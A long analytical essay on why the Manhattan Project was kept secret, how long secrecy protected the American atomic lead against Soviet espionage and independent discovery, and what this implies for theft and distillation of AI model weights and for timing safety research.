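In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, they rejected the open atomic world that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged on them. They also agreed, in the Hyde Park aide-memoire, that they "might perhaps, after mature consideration" drop a finished bomb on Japan, and that they should warn the Japanese to expect more such attacks until Japan surrendered. Makhijani notes that the summary of the meeting has no mention of using the bomb against Germany.

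At the same meeting, the two leaders rejected openness and named Japan as a possible target. No other wartime document combines monopoly and later use so neatly. But the document's wording is cautious and does not support Groves's later recollection that nobody at the top ever questioned whether to use the bomb.

Roosevelt's advisers disagreed with him about secrecy. On 19 September 1944 Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's colleague on the project, contacted Stimson to urge the release of selected information. They argued that a free country could not keep the secret for long. Bush learned only some days later that Roosevelt had already signed the aide-memoire.

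### The end of the German threat

In late 1944 an American intelligence mission code-named Alsos found that Germany had made almost no progress towards a bomb. Officials kept the American project secret and continued it at full speed, although they could have relaxed the secrecy if its main purpose had been defence against a German bomb. This counts against the purely defensive explanation, but it does not show whether the motive was monopoly or surprise, because the United States was still fighting Japan and could have wanted to use the bomb there without warning.

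The news persuaded at least one scientist to leave. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left in December 1944. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, quotes him explaining that he resigned as soon as he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project. Makhijani adds that once Rotblat announced his decision, he was not allowed to discuss it with his colleagues. So the security rules also kept his reasoning from people who might have agreed with it.

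According to the Nuclear Museum's biography, Rotblat also remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the true purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. If Groves said this, it is strong support for the claim, because the head of the project was describing the bomb as a weapon against an ally months before anyone could be sure that Germany had no bomb.

Wellerstein (2012) notes in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that Rotblat apparently first made his account of his departure public in a 1985 article. That was 41 years after the dinner, and Groves was dead. Wellerstein also warns that the familiar version, in which Rotblat left purely out of ethical conviction, is too simple.

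But Groves himself admitted, in an interview for a film by Freed (1963), that almost from the start he had wanted to keep the project's secrets from Russia as well as from Germany and Japan. He explained that the American people had paid for the work, so it was not his to give away. According to Ord, when the Soviet Union formally asked for a kilogram of purified uranium during the war, American officials sent material they had deliberately left impure.

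Rotblat's memory is therefore believable evidence of how Groves felt, but much weaker evidence of why the United States built the bomb, since Groves did not start the project or decide its purpose. Wanting to keep a weapon from the Soviet Union is also very different from wanting to subdue the country.

### Groves's memorandum and the value of surprise

Groves's memorandum to Stimson of 23 April 1945 is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time and for a superior who had to make decisions. Groves reported that Germany could no longer use an atomic bomb in the war and that Japan had no prospect of one. The United States therefore no longer faced the threat it had set out to deter. Yet he described extraordinary secrecy still in force. Officials carried the project's reports to the president by hand and returned them to Groves, so that only one office held them. Staff avoided words such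 as "plutonium" and "fission" outside the project, and the press had agreed not to print them.

Groves also looked beyond the war, and now treated a lead over other countries as an aim in its own right. He wrote that the United States "must maintain the leadership in the field of atomics which ...". He called for more uranium, better bombs and fundamental research "so as to retain our present lead in the field".

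But Groves explained the security measures to Stimson by the project's "tremendous importance", not as a way to keep that lead. He also expected them to ease, and he passed on a proposal for a committee that would advise the government "when secrecy is no longer in full effect".

Groves was also probably simplifying the history when he wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Bush had Germany in mind when he wrote of "the enemy" in 1942, and the earliest known discussion of Japanese targets was in May 1943. Groves could fairly claim that planners had leaned towards Japan for two years.

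Later official explanations describe surprise as the main purpose of the project's secrecy. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, security was meant to keep the Axis powers ignorant of Allied interest in atomic weapons, and to make Germany less likely to speed up its own work or resort to spying and sabotage. The Center says the most significant purpose for military effectiveness was to let the Allies use the bomb with "maximum surprise". Groves told Freed in 1963 that surprise was "the major purpose of the secrecy".

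These two accounts are not fully independent, because the Center's historians drew on Groves's recollections. They still matter, because neither Groves nor an official counterintelligence body had an obvious reason to play down defence. But they support only half of the claim, since an army can want surprise without caring whether its rivals build the same weapon five years later.

### The Interim Committee and the Franck Report

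In May 1945 Stimson appointed a small group, the Interim Committee, to consider the problems the bomb would raise at the end of the war. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, writes that its members concentrated on how to announce the bomb and on a law to govern atomic energy at home. They gave only the vaguest thought to the international consequences. They also discussed how to use the bomb against Japan.

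James Byrnes, who represented President Truman on the committee and soon became his secretary of state, comes closest to fitting the claim. According to a biography that Makhijani cites, Byrnes opposed sharing any atomic research with the Soviet Union. He also wanted the United States to use the bomb quickly and without warning.

Byrnes also worried about the reaction at home, and in March 1945 he had warned Roosevelt that if the project failed, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". By the end of that month it had cost nearly $1.5 billion, and almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for. Jack Madigan, an official in the War Department, joked that if the project succeeded there would be no investigation, and if it failed Congress would investigate nothing else. Because secrecy had postponed the argument over the cost, officials had a reason to show results before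 the war ended. This motive was unrelated to monopoly and may have made them more likely to use the bomb.

Some of the project's scientists tried to prevent a surprise attack on Japan. In June 1945 a University of Chicago committee led by the physicist James Franck wrote the Franck Report, which proposed showing the bomb to international observers in an uninhabited place before any use against Japan. The scientists feared that an unannounced attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement to control the weapon. According to Wellerstein, the people in power never took the Chicago proposals seriously.

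Groves gave Freed military reasons for rejecting a demonstration. He said it would have removed the shock that he believed drove Japan to surrender, and that Japanese forces would have tried much harder to shoot down the aircraft carrying the next bomb. But he also said that a demonstration would have caused "a terrific argument in this country", with scientists asking why the bomb was not better designed. If he was right, secrecy protected the plan from American criticism as well as from Japanese interference.

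Groves held it against the Chicago group that they objected only after Germany surrendered. He thought they hated Germany but not Japan, and that they had spare time. This criticism is unfair if Bethe and Seaborg remembered correctly, because scientists who believed the bomb was meant for Germany had no reason to protest earlier about dropping it on Japan.

Not every opponent of secrecy opposed using the bomb. When Szilard circulated a petition against its use in July 1945, the physicist Edward Teller replied that he did not feel entitled to object to how the military used the weapon. Teller thought that combat use "might even be the best thing", because it could convince the public that another war would be fatal. He felt entitled to take up only one cause, ending secrecy about the broad issues. Szilard had campaigned for secrecy in 1939, but Groves, who now enforced it, was looking for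 ways to act against him. According to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser, who had known Szilard for years.

### What stayed secret after Hiroshima

After the bombings, the United States ended some of the secrecy at once and kept the rest. President Truman announced the bomb's existence on the day of the attack on Hiroshima, as one would expect if the government had hidden it to achieve surprise. The Smyth Report followed on 12 August, three days before the end of the war. On 2 August officials were still arguing over whether to publish it, and the British representatives strongly resisted. Wellerstein, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says he can think of "no other parallel situation in history" to a state using such a weapon and then immediately publishing a book about how it was made.

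Groves had commissioned the *Smyth Report* because he knew that the scientists would soon return to their universities and their knowledge would leak. Ord explains that by publishing a good deal, Groves could clearly mark the rest as secret and threaten to prosecute anyone who disclosed it. The report did not mention implosion, the technique of setting off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core with explosives. In his foreword, Groves told readers that military security still prevented a full account (Groves and Smyth, 1945).

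With Germany defeated and Japan about to surrender, secrecy about implosion could matter only against future rivals. In November 1945 a committee of leading scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, drew up rules for releasing wartime research. Wellerstein writes that they graded information by how dangerous it was, whereas in wartime it had been classed only as safe or dangerous, and that later American policy grew out of their rules. The atomic energy law of 1946 then cut off even Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, and neither fear of Germany nor the need for surprise can explain that decision.

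Either a wish to stay ahead or fear of the Soviet Union can explain American secrecy. By 1946 the two motives were hard to tell apart, since officials who feared a Soviet bomb naturally wanted to delay it. Some experts thought secrecy was futile. TIME reported that Irving Langmuir, a scientist at General Electric, said it would not save the United States because several other countries had the necessary skills.

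### How much this proves

The finding about surprise does not show that officials had a hidden motive for secrecy. Armies routinely hide when and how they will attack, and the United States was at war, losing about 250 men a day in the Pacific by Groves's own figure. People expected a general to keep a decisive weapon secret until he could use it. An argument that the bombing was wrong therefore has to rest on the bombing itself rather than on the secrecy beforehand.

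The officials also wanted different things, so it is misleading to speak of a single purpose behind the secrecy. In 1944 Bush and Conant favoured releasing some information, but Roosevelt and Churchill did not. Groves cared a lot about the postwar lead, but he did not make the final decision even on targets. He wanted to bomb Kyoto first, but Stimson refused because of the city's cultural importance, even though Groves asked him to reconsider at least half a dozen times.

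Wellerstein's explanation, that the project drifted, is more persuasive. The Americans began it as a deterrent to a German bomb, and as they spent more on it, they came to assume, mostly without debate, that they would use the bomb they were building. Fewer than a dozen people were allowed to consider wartime policy, so hardly anyone could notice the change and object. On this account, secrecy made the switch from Germany to Japan much easier, though officials did not adopt it for that purpose.

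Wellerstein may overstate how defensive the project was at first, since Bush was already writing about a war-winning weapon in March 1942. Still, his account fits the documents better than the idea of a monopoly planned from the start. Fear of Germany explains the early secrecy well, but it explains less and less after 1943. By the spring of 1945, officials were using secrecy to protect a surprise attack and, increasingly, the American lead.

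### Programmes with no plan for early use

The claim does not extend easily to other programmes. The Soviet Union was behind in the race for the bomb, so it had no monopoly to protect. Ord judges that its programme was much less secret than the American one, perhaps because it had less to lose from spies. The main laboratory was in Moscow rather than in a desert. When the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his first visit and asked for directions, a child told him it was over the fence "where they're making the atomic bomb". Britain, which was also behind, told Parliament about its bomb more than four years before its first test.

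We would expect this if states hide more when they are ahead, but the evidence is thin, and states that were behind kept important secrets too. Truman, not the Soviet Union, announced the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. The Soviet Union had no monopoly to defend, and it was hardly preparing a surprise attack when it had tested only one design and the United States already had a stockpile. It may have wanted to avoid provoking the United States before it had more bombs.

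The claim fits weaker states and treaty-breakers worst. Iraq hid its programme after 1981 largely to avoid another air raid, and the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons because it had promised not to have any. Israel and South Africa kept their bombs as a last resort, with no known plan for early use. All of these governments may have imagined using their weapons one day, but if "later use" includes any possible use in a future war, the claim is true of almost every weapon and doesn't explain the secrecy.

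The claim fits best for capabilities that depend on surprise, such as the American methods for tracking Soviet submarines. The state intends to use these in a war, though it may have no particular war in mind. The claim also fits a state that is clearly ahead and wants to stay there, as the United States did in 1945. Such a state still has a reason for secrecy after the original enemy has surrendered.

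## How long secrecy protects a lead

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, although General Groves had talked of twenty. Spying explains part of the difference. A rival can also make the same discoveries itself, read what the leader publishes, learn from a public explosion that the weapon works, or notice that the leader's scientists have stopped publishing. In early 1939, before the United States had a bomb project, physicists were already arguing about how long secrecy could last.

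### Szilard's attempt at self-censorship

Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933. By 1935 he wanted nuclear physicists to share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and, because he had patented it, suspected him of wanting money. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard tried again, but Fermi dismissed the idea with "Nuts!"

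On 2 February Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the Paris team, that he might soon cable to ask for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission experiments and did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the Paris team published its finding that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons. At the end of that month Szilard's circle cabled a full proposal. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and groups in New York and Washington agreed to hold back papers.

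Joliot-Curie turned the proposal down. He believed in open science, and he thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. As far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting the pact, and he doubted that everyone would keep to it. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and the money for its work on nuclear power. On 22 April *Nature* printed the team's estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

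Weart thinks Szilard came "within an inch of success". Only Paris and Columbia University in New York were doing this kind of experiment, so an agreement between the two might have kept the number secret for a while, though probably not for long. Ord points out that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each worked out the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of learning about fission.

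Self-censorship worked better in 1940, when Szilard asked Fermi not to publish his measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. The number was very small, which meant that graphite could make a reactor work. Fermi lost his temper at the request, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to agree. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. It might also have made no difference. Soviet physicists described graphite's qualities in an American journal that same year and, according to Ord, the countries that could have used their paper seem to have missed it.

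Physicists closed the gaps in this voluntary system only after a mistake. In June 1940, as the German army was defeating France, two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee held back the sensitive ones and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates, so that physicists would still get credit for their work, which had been one of Joliot-Curie's worries.

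### A formula for the lead

A simple formula separates the ways in which a rival catches up:

**Lead = the rival's unaided time − the time saved by espionage, publication, proof that the weapon works, and inference from silence**

Unaided time is the period between the leader's success and the date when the rival would have succeeded without learning anything from the leader. It depends on the rival's resources and how quickly its scientists make discoveries independently.

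Soviet scientists discovered a good deal independently, but they also missed important things. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a RAND study, based largely on Soviet scientific journals in the Library of Congress, which found that Soviet atomic work had begun at about the same time as American work. But Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium and graphite or heavy water form a uniform mixture, and concluded correctly that such a reactor would need enriched uranium. Szilard had realised in 1939 that a reactor could use ordinary uranium if lumps of it were spaced in a lattice.

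Western secrecy itself gave the Soviet Union a clue about the bomb. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Soviet forces, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign journals. According to the website Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume. The letter may not have saved much time. Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and Soviet intelligence had heard of the Western work in September 1941.

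The bombing of Hiroshima was much harder to miss. Until then, paying for a bomb project was a gamble, because nobody knew whether success would take years or decades. Ord compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays but only a high enough bid wins anything. After Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership knew that the money would buy a weapon. According to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based on Russian publications, the project then became the country's top priority, with hundreds of institutes, design bureaus and factories working on it. Using the bomb therefore shortened the American lead, however well Groves kept the designs secret.

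### What the Smyth Report gave away

The Smyth Report, which Groves had commissioned to define what scientists could discuss, described separating uranium isotopes, building reactors and producing plutonium. Ord thinks it would have greatly helped most countries starting a programme. The Soviet Union got less from it because its spies had already supplied much of the same information, but an official American report was still useful for checking that information, which could be wrong.

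Soviet readers did learn something from an attempt to censor the report. A sentence in the first version mentioned reactor poisoning, in which some fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Poisoning had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors from working. Officials had meant to keep the problem secret, so they cut the sentence from the next edition. According to Ord, the Soviets compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and the deletion alerted them to the importance of poisoning. The Russian translation largely followed the later edition but included the missing sentence.

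### What the spies took

Soviet agents stole a large amount of information. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic bomb project, noted that his latest batch of documents ran to about 3,000 pages. Ord lists the most important pieces of information with their sources, and marks a name as doubtful where historians are unsure who the source was.

| Date | Source | What the Soviet Union learned |
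|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister | A summary of the MAUD report, Britain's study of whether a bomb was feasible |
| Early 1942 | Several agents | The United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb |
| March 1943 | Possibly Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme | Reactors could run on unenriched uranium and would make plutonium, which could fuel a bomb |
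| February 1945 | Possibly Donald Maclean, a British diplomat | The United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium |
| March 1945 | Unknown | Implosion could be a useful technique |
| September 1945 | David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the explosive lenses and the initiator in the implosion bomb |
| October 1945 | Klaus Fuchs | A very detailed description of the implosion bomb |

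The first leak came almost a year before the army set up the Manhattan Project, according to a history by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. Moscow may also have heard of implosion earlier than the table shows, since Ord separately credits Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, with describing the bomb in October 1944.

Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave the same figure for Fuchs alone in *United States News and World Report* in 1950, according to the newspaper story *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The historian David Holloway estimates months or even years, in an account by Carnegie Corporation (1995). Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the first Soviet bomb, thought the spies were getting too much of the credit. *The Khariton version*,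 which he wrote with Smirnov, rejects the claim that intelligence officers rather than physicists were responsible for the bomb. Both Khariton and the intelligence veterans he was answering had an interest in claiming credit for their own side.

### Working out the American lead

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the American Trinity test of 16 July 1945. If spying saved the Soviet programme 12 to 24 months, then without it the American monopoly would have lasted five to six years, until some time between August 1950 and August 1951.

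This calculation is rough because the savings overlap. The Soviet Union learned about plutonium from spies in March 1943 and would otherwise have learned about it from the Smyth Report in August 1945, so stealing that fact could have saved at most 29 months. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, bases his own estimate of two years mainly on this gap.

Information also saves time only if nothing else is delaying the work. Kurchatov thought that uranium the Soviets found in defeated Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. Without it, they might have had to wait for fuel before they could use a stolen reactor design. The saving of one or two years that people attribute to spies therefore depended partly on captured uranium, though nobody can say exactly how much.

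### Forecasts of the monopoly

American officials had to guess the length of their lead while they still had it. The first Soviet test surprised nearly all of them.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected time to a Soviet bomb | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | 1944 | 3–4 years | 1947–1948 |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7–10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–1955 |
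| Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15–20 years if done in complete secrecy | 1960–1965 |
| CIA | July 1948 | 2 years at the earliest, most probably 5 | 1950 or 1953 |

According to OSTI, Bush and Conant made their forecast as part of an argument for sharing scientific information under international control. If they were counting from 1944, the Soviet test came slightly later than they expected. The figures for Groves and Szilard come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, which found that people with more access to secret information tended to predict a longer monopoly, and so made larger errors.

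One reason was that Groves, unlike most physicists, knew how much of the world's uranium the United States and Britain had bought up. He reasonably expected a uranium shortage to delay the Soviet Union, and it did, but he underestimated how far Stalin would go to overcome it. Stalin could starve the civilian economy, strip factories from Eastern Europe and send prospectors across Central Asia. Groves also knew more than most people about Soviet spying, but according to Gordin he seems to have left it out of his forecast.

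Szilard's date of 1951 falls within the range the formula gives for a Soviet Union without spies. He may have judged Soviet physicists correctly and overlooked only the help they were getting from spies.

The intelligence analysts' forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became less accurate over time. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces their estimate from a range of 1950–1953, given in 1946, to a firm preference for 1953. In the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, they called mid-1950 the earliest "remotely possible" date. They repeated the 1953 forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

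The analysts forecasting the Soviet bomb had taken the American timetable as their model, and made too little allowance for espionage, published information, captured German scientists and the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. They also trusted prewar geological surveys over better evidence. In early 1947 a source in a German chemical works reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when the United States made only three to five tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was in making uranium metal, and the shipments implied that the Soviets could be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts concluded that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for this, and did not change their forecast.

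Overconfidence also made the Americans slower to investigate Soviet progress. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how the United States dismantled much of the organisation that had correctly judged the German bomb project. American leaders assumed they had years, perhaps decades, to build a replacement before the Soviet Union could catch up.

Stimson thought his colleagues put too much weight on how long the Soviets would take to get the bomb. In the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he gave a minimum of four years and a maximum of twenty, and argued that it was far more important for the Soviets to be willing partners when they got it.

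### Why a stolen design is not a bomb

Groves overestimated the American lead, but he had good reasons to think that copying the bomb would be difficult. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes how Groves consulted the companies that had built the Manhattan Project's factories. The president of DuPont said that his firm had needed help from 10,000 to 15,000 other companies to finish the plutonium plant on time. A Union Carbide executive described a uranium plant with more than five million delicate barriers, and thought the Soviets would need five years just to develop the barrier. In 1948 Groves told magazine readers that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb within a decade even if it had received complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. The Soviet Union built one in four years without reproducing every American factory.

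Britain illustrates his point better. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union its best information. The British government therefore had legitimate access to people who knew how to design a bomb, but it did not test one until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Britain had less money and started later, and secret information could not make up for that.

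Much of what an experienced team knows is also hard to write down. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice, such as handling plutonium safely. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that written information is rarely enough for a technology like the bomb. He said the Soviets used Fuchs's data to coordinate their research, check their own results and set a goal, rather than treating it as a finished blueprint.

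He concludes that nuclear secrets are probably worth much less than the American classification system assumes. But he grants that secrecy may be worthwhile if it even slightly delays a country seeking the bomb and raises its costs, since the delay leaves more time for diplomacy. The argument is hard to test because nobody can observe how quickly the same country would have built a bomb with better information.

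### Secrets that others can work out

Secrecy protects a lead for the shortest time when a competent outsider can work out the secret from public sources. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes a group of American physicists who sent a book on nuclear fission to the publisher McGraw-Hill in early 1946. They got into trouble over secrecy, although they wrote in the book that any physicist in the world could have learned the same things from the Smyth Report and recent journals.

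In March 1979 the US government persuaded a federal judge to bar *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. It relied on the Restricted Data rule, even though Morland had seen no classified documents. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed another amateur's letter describing much of the same design. The magazine then published the article.

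The injunction had delayed Morland by about six months, but it could not stop other people from following the same reasoning. The lawsuit also drew attention to the article and suggested that he had got something right, much as the missing sentence in the Smyth Report had pointed to reactor poisoning. Officials faced a dilemma, because ignoring the article meant letting a magazine print what they believed was a dangerous secret. But the article was of limited use to anyone without an advanced weapons programme, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off.

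### Theft and copying of AI models

An AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb. In his interview with D'Agostino, Wellerstein contrasted nuclear secrets with the code of a computer virus, which is itself the finished technology. A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it responds, are closer to the virus. A thief would still need suitable chips and software to run the model, but would not have to repeat the training. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that the files can be terabytes in size, but that anyone with unrestricted access could trivially copy them.

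If a rival steals the weights, the lead therefore depends on how soon it steals them and gets them running. Suppose a rival would need 12 months to match a new model unaided. If published research saves it three months and copying from the model's outputs saves another three, the lead is six months. But if the rival steals the weights two months after the leader finishes training and takes one month to get them running, the lead is three months, even if the rival would have needed ten years to build the model itself.

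However, the thief gets only that model, and its weights contain little of the tacit knowledge that went into making them. To train a better one, the thief needs its own chips, data and experienced researchers, so it may fall behind again when the leader finishes the next version.

Researchers at RAND have proposed five levels of security for advanced models. The lowest is meant to stop hobbyists, and the highest to stop the most capable state espionage organisations, which can have more than a thousand staff. These organisations could attack a company's network, recruit its employees and tamper with its hardware at the same time. Sella Nevo, who led the study, said in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. A secret national AI project would face the same difficulty once it started using its models.

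Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The officials are experienced, but their warning is not evidence that a particular company has lost its best model. A successful theft might stay secret for years, as Fuchs's did.

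A rival can also copy a model without breaking in. In distillation, developers put many questions to a strong model and train their own model to imitate its answers. This reproduces the model's behaviour rather than its weights, and the copy may be worse at tasks the questions didn't cover. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's o1 model to build R1. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, which is a reason for some caution about the accusation, but distillation works and a company can't fully prevent it while selling access to its model.

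The release dates of these two models give a rough measure of the lag. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1 and less than two months after the full version. But OpenAI was using o1 internally before the public could, so its real lead was longer than the gap between the releases. Outsiders can't measure a lead properly if a company doesn't say when it finished training a model, and a single pair of models is a weak basis for a general estimate.

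### Can safety work wait for a lead?

Ord argues from the history of atomic spying that one proposed strategy for AI would fail. Under this strategy, developers would first make their systems more powerful, then work on safety and control just before the systems reach strong general intelligence. Even with security as good as that of Los Alamos, Ord expects key ideas to leak within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving the leader almost no time for safety work.

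The atomic case does not quite support this, because an idea can leak long before a rival can use it. The Soviet Union learned about plutonium in March 1943 and tested its first bomb more than six years later. Fuchs delivered his detailed description of the implosion bomb almost four years before the test. American security failed badly, yet the United States still had a four-year lead, which would be a long time to do safety research. Ord also accepts that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including many communist sympathisers in Western universities. He says he is guessing that spying will remain highly effective.

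His conclusion is more convincing for AI than his historical evidence suggests. After its spies had stolen the bomb's secrets, the Soviet Union still needed uranium and heavy industry, which slowed it down. A rival AI developer with plenty of chips could steal a model's weights and use them without a comparable obstacle. If the rival has few chips, the leader may keep a useful advantage even after a theft.

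The forecasts support Ord's conclusion more strongly than the spying does. A developer that postpones safety work until it is ahead needs to know how long its lead will last. The Americans did not know this in the 1940s, even though they had only one serious rival and understood the weapon thoroughly. Groves's longest estimate was about five times the actual lead. An AI company has several rivals, some of which may have unreleased or stolen models.

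Some safety research has to wait until there is a model to test. A lead would be valuable for that work, and good security might lengthen the lead. But a developer can study how to test and control its models while still building them, and it would be reckless to leave that work for a period that may last only a few weeks.

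## How secrecy changes what gets built and who gets hurt

Secrecy changes how people behave inside a weapons programme. Officials who expect little scrutiny approve different projects, and workers who do not know what they are handling cannot judge the dangers. When something goes wrong, people living nearby may not hear about it for decades.

### Ideas that officials will try only in secret

Most research on organisations suggests that open ones are better at inventing things, because their staff share ideas. Yet American intelligence and military agencies, which discourage sharing, produced the first reconnaissance satellites, along with failures such as an attempt to turn cats into listening devices. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) explains this with a mathematical model of a researcher who has a risky idea and a manager who must approve the finished device.

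In an open agency, the researcher needs the manager's permission even for a pilot study. He has to decide before anyone knows whether the idea works, and he would take most of the blame if the study proved wasteful or scandalous. In a secretive agency, the researcher can run the study without telling him, but she then takes most of the blame if it is discovered. If the results are good, she can show them to the manager, who takes on most of the responsibility for what follows when he approves the device.

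| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| π | The true effect of the finished device on the agency's goals, good or bad | Unknown |
| e0 | The effect that both people expect before any research | 1 |
| m | The result of the pilot study, an imperfect indication of π | Unknown until the study |
| θ | The improvement that the study itself makes to the device | Included in the next row |
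| e1 | The effect they expect if the study gives a result good enough for the manager to approve the device | e1 + θ = 10 |
| λ | The chance, judged beforehand, of such a result | 0.30 |
| k_D, k_R | The political cost of the research to the manager (the "decider") and to the researcher | 4 and 2 |
| c_D, c_R | The political cost to each of them of deploying the device | 2 and 2 |
| x | The share of that cost a person pays when the other one made the decision | 0.25 |

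A result is good enough if, after seeing m, the manager expects the improved device to be worth more than c_D, his cost of deploying it. Before the study he has a chance λ of seeing such a result, which would bring him e1 + θ − c_D. He refuses to approve the research if this expected gain is smaller than its political cost:

**λ < k_D / (e1 + θ − c_D)**

A researcher acting in secret pays the full cost of the research but only a share x of her cost of deployment, because the manager makes that decision. She goes ahead if:

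**λ > k_R / (e1 + θ − c_R x)**

In the example, the manager's threshold is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50 and the researcher's is 2 ÷ 9.5, or about 0.21. The agency therefore tries an idea with a 0.30 chance only if the researcher can work in secret.

| Chance of a good result | Manager's expected gain from open research | Researcher's expected gain from secret research | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −2.80 | −0.58 | Nobody tries it |
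| 0.30 | −1.60 | +0.85 | The researcher tries it in secret |
| 0.60 | +0.80 | +3.70 | The manager approves it openly |

In the last row the researcher prefers to ask permission, because the manager then takes most of the blame for the research as well.

Another condition in the model rules out ideas so promising that the manager would deploy the device without any study. Joseph and Poznansky print it as e0 < k_D, which looks like a slip. A manager who skips the study pays for deployment but not for research, so he should compare e0 with c_D. The example satisfies both versions, since 1 is less than both 4 and 2.

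The manager can benefit from not knowing what the researcher is doing. At a chance of 0.30, he expects to lose 1.6 by approving the study openly. If the researcher runs it without his knowledge, he bears only a quarter of his research cost and expects to gain 1.4. If he investigates, he must either take responsibility for the study or stop it, and stopping it gains him nothing. Joseph and Poznansky conclude that a manager may choose not to check on his staff even when checking is free and he suspects what he would find.

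In the example, this holds as long as he would bear less than 60% of the full cost of research he did not know about. If Congress made managers answer for more than that, he would look into the project and end it. Joseph and Poznansky suggest that Congress might prefer not to, because legislators want the inventions too and because closer supervision gives foreign spies more chances to learn about them.

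The model works even if the manager and the researcher care equally about scandal. This is surprising, because most theories of this kind assume that subordinates hide things only when they want something different from their superiors. But the effect is then fairly small. If the research reduced both their payoffs by 4, the researcher's threshold would rise to 0.42, and secrecy would matter only for ideas with a chance of success between 0.42 and 0.50. Most of the gap in the example comes from choosing a researcher who minds scandal less than the manager does. Joseph and Poznansky call the ideal recruits "unscrupulous patriots", who don't worry much about how they do the research but report the results honestly because they don't want a bad device in the field.

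In the model, all the political damage falls on the two officials. Harm to someone in an experiment counts only if it might later cause trouble for the officials. A secret study can therefore look worthwhile to both of them even if it injures people who never agreed to take part.

### CORONA and MKULTRA

Joseph and Poznansky test the model on two projects of the 1950s, one of which produced a great success and the other a scandal.

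In the mid-1950s, before anyone had put a satellite into orbit, the US Air Force was planning one that could photograph the Soviet Union. Air Force Secretary Donald Quarles refused to start serious development and barred even a mock-up without his approval. He preferred proven technology and was under pressure to cut spending, and the government had promised to keep space peaceful. The project was classified, but it was open in the model's sense because its staff had to ask their superiors before testing anything and reported the details to Congress.

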